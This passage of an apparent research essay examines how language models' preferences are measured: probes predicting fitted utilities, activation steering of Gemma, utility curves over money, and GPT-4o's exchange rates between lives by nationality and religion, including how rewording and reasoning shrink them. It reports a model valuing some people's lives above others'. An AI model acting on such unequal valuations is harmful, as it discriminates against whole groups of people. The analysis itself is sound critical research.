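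A fair check would have to leave those sums of money out of the probe's training data. Activations usually contain thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on only 500 outcomes could reproduce all of their fitted utilities, including the errors. A swap in its output might then repeat one of those errors. A probe trained on kayaks, horses and policies and then applied to money could not have memorised the order of the sums.

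Gilg and colleagues measured which of two tasks a model chose to complete, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained probes on 4,000 tasks to predict those utilities. On 1,000 new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the fitted utilities for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left out a whole topic during training, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

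These probes are accurate, but not accurate enough to settle the order of neighbouring sums. With a correlation of 0.867, a probe's predictions are typically off by half a standard deviation, and with 0.943, by a third. If the utilities have a standard deviation of about 1 and rise by 0.5 ln(N), the gap between $600,000 and $800,000 is only 0.14. Most of the probe's error would probably be the same for two such similar sentences, but it might still swap them occasionally. Mazeika's remark that this would be "really weird" is therefore too strong for neighbouring sums, though it is fair for $10 and $10,000, where the gap would be about 3.5.

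Probes can also show whether an internal value influences the choice. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The probability that the model chose a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to about 99% with the strongest push in its favour. A random direction of the same size had no effect. In a reversal, steering could measure how firm the preference is. If a slight push towards the $10,000 changes the answer, the model was close to indifferent.

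A higher reading for $10 still wouldn't explain why the model preferred it. The probes also gave different readings for true and false statements, with averages 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma, so the reading for "You receive $10" might be higher because the statement is more believable. The readings also depend on the model's role. They were higher for harmless tasks when the model was the default assistant, and higher for harmful tasks when it played the evil character. Comparing readings across roles would help test the assistant explanation, but Gilg and colleagues studied tasks and did not vary the amount of a good.

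### Which exchange rates would survive

How much damage reversals do to an exchange rate depends on how steeply utility rises with the amount. Suppose the curves for two goods have the same slope a and differ in height by Δb. One unit of the more valued good then has the same utility as

N = e^(Δb/a)

units of the other. If Δb is 0.5, the exchange rate is about 2.7 when a is 0.5, but about 148 when a is 0.1. A model that hardly distinguishes one life from 100 can therefore produce an enormous exchange rate from a small difference between countries.

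The number of reversals helps to identify such cases even if all the reversals are noise. Suppose each amount is double the previous one, and the estimated gap between neighbours has a standard error of 0.11, as in the earlier calculation. Noise would reverse fewer than one in 1,000 neighbouring pairs if the slope is 0.5, and about one in four if it is 0.1. An error of 0.03 in the height of a curve changes the exchange rate by 6% in the first case and by 35% in the second. So if reversals are noise, large exchange rates between goods with few reversals still stand, but those between goods with many reversals need much wider margins of error.

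If the reversals are real, the logarithmic curve is wrong for that good, and the good has no single exchange rate. In the example where the model likes $100 best, $10 and $1,000 have the same utility. If a kayak also has that utility, it is worth both sums. Researchers could still report which amounts the model prefers to a kayak, but they couldn't state a single price. Only exchange rates involving goods with confirmed reversals would be affected. A reversal in money would not by itself invalidate a rate between Japanese and American lives, because each of those curves contains only numbers of lives.

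The explanations that don't involve unusual values can undermine the exchange rates more. If the model misreads numbers, the errors would partly cancel out between countries, since the same numbers appear with each. Errors from treating the outcomes as news would not cancel out, because the same news can imply different things in different places. The critic reran the exchange-rate experiments on GPT-4o with both consequences spelled out. The table shows the value of one life relative to a Japanese life in the first two rows, and relative to an atheist's life in the last two.

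| Group | Original wording | Consequences spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian | 0.17 | 0.73 |

If the model had treated the original question as a choice between lives, the exchange rates should have stayed the same. Each option's value would now be the value of the people saved minus the value of those who die, which doubles the gap between the options without moving the point of indifference. Instead, the rate between American and Japanese lives fell from about 6.2:1 to about 1.7:1. The order of the groups did not change, though the critic was unsure whether the remaining differences were larger than the noise.

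Reasoning has a similar effect. Mazeika said that letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and he compared the results without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking in people. Reasoning also removed many of the reversals that Ajayi and colleagues inferred in GPT models. When GPT-4o could answer "no preference", its ranking of countries disappeared.

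Whether reversals are real or noise, the evidence doesn't support predicting that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life in a real decision. It supports the narrower claim that GPT-4o tends to favour Nigerian lives over Japanese ones, and Japanese lives over American ones, when it has to answer immediately and cannot declare a tie.
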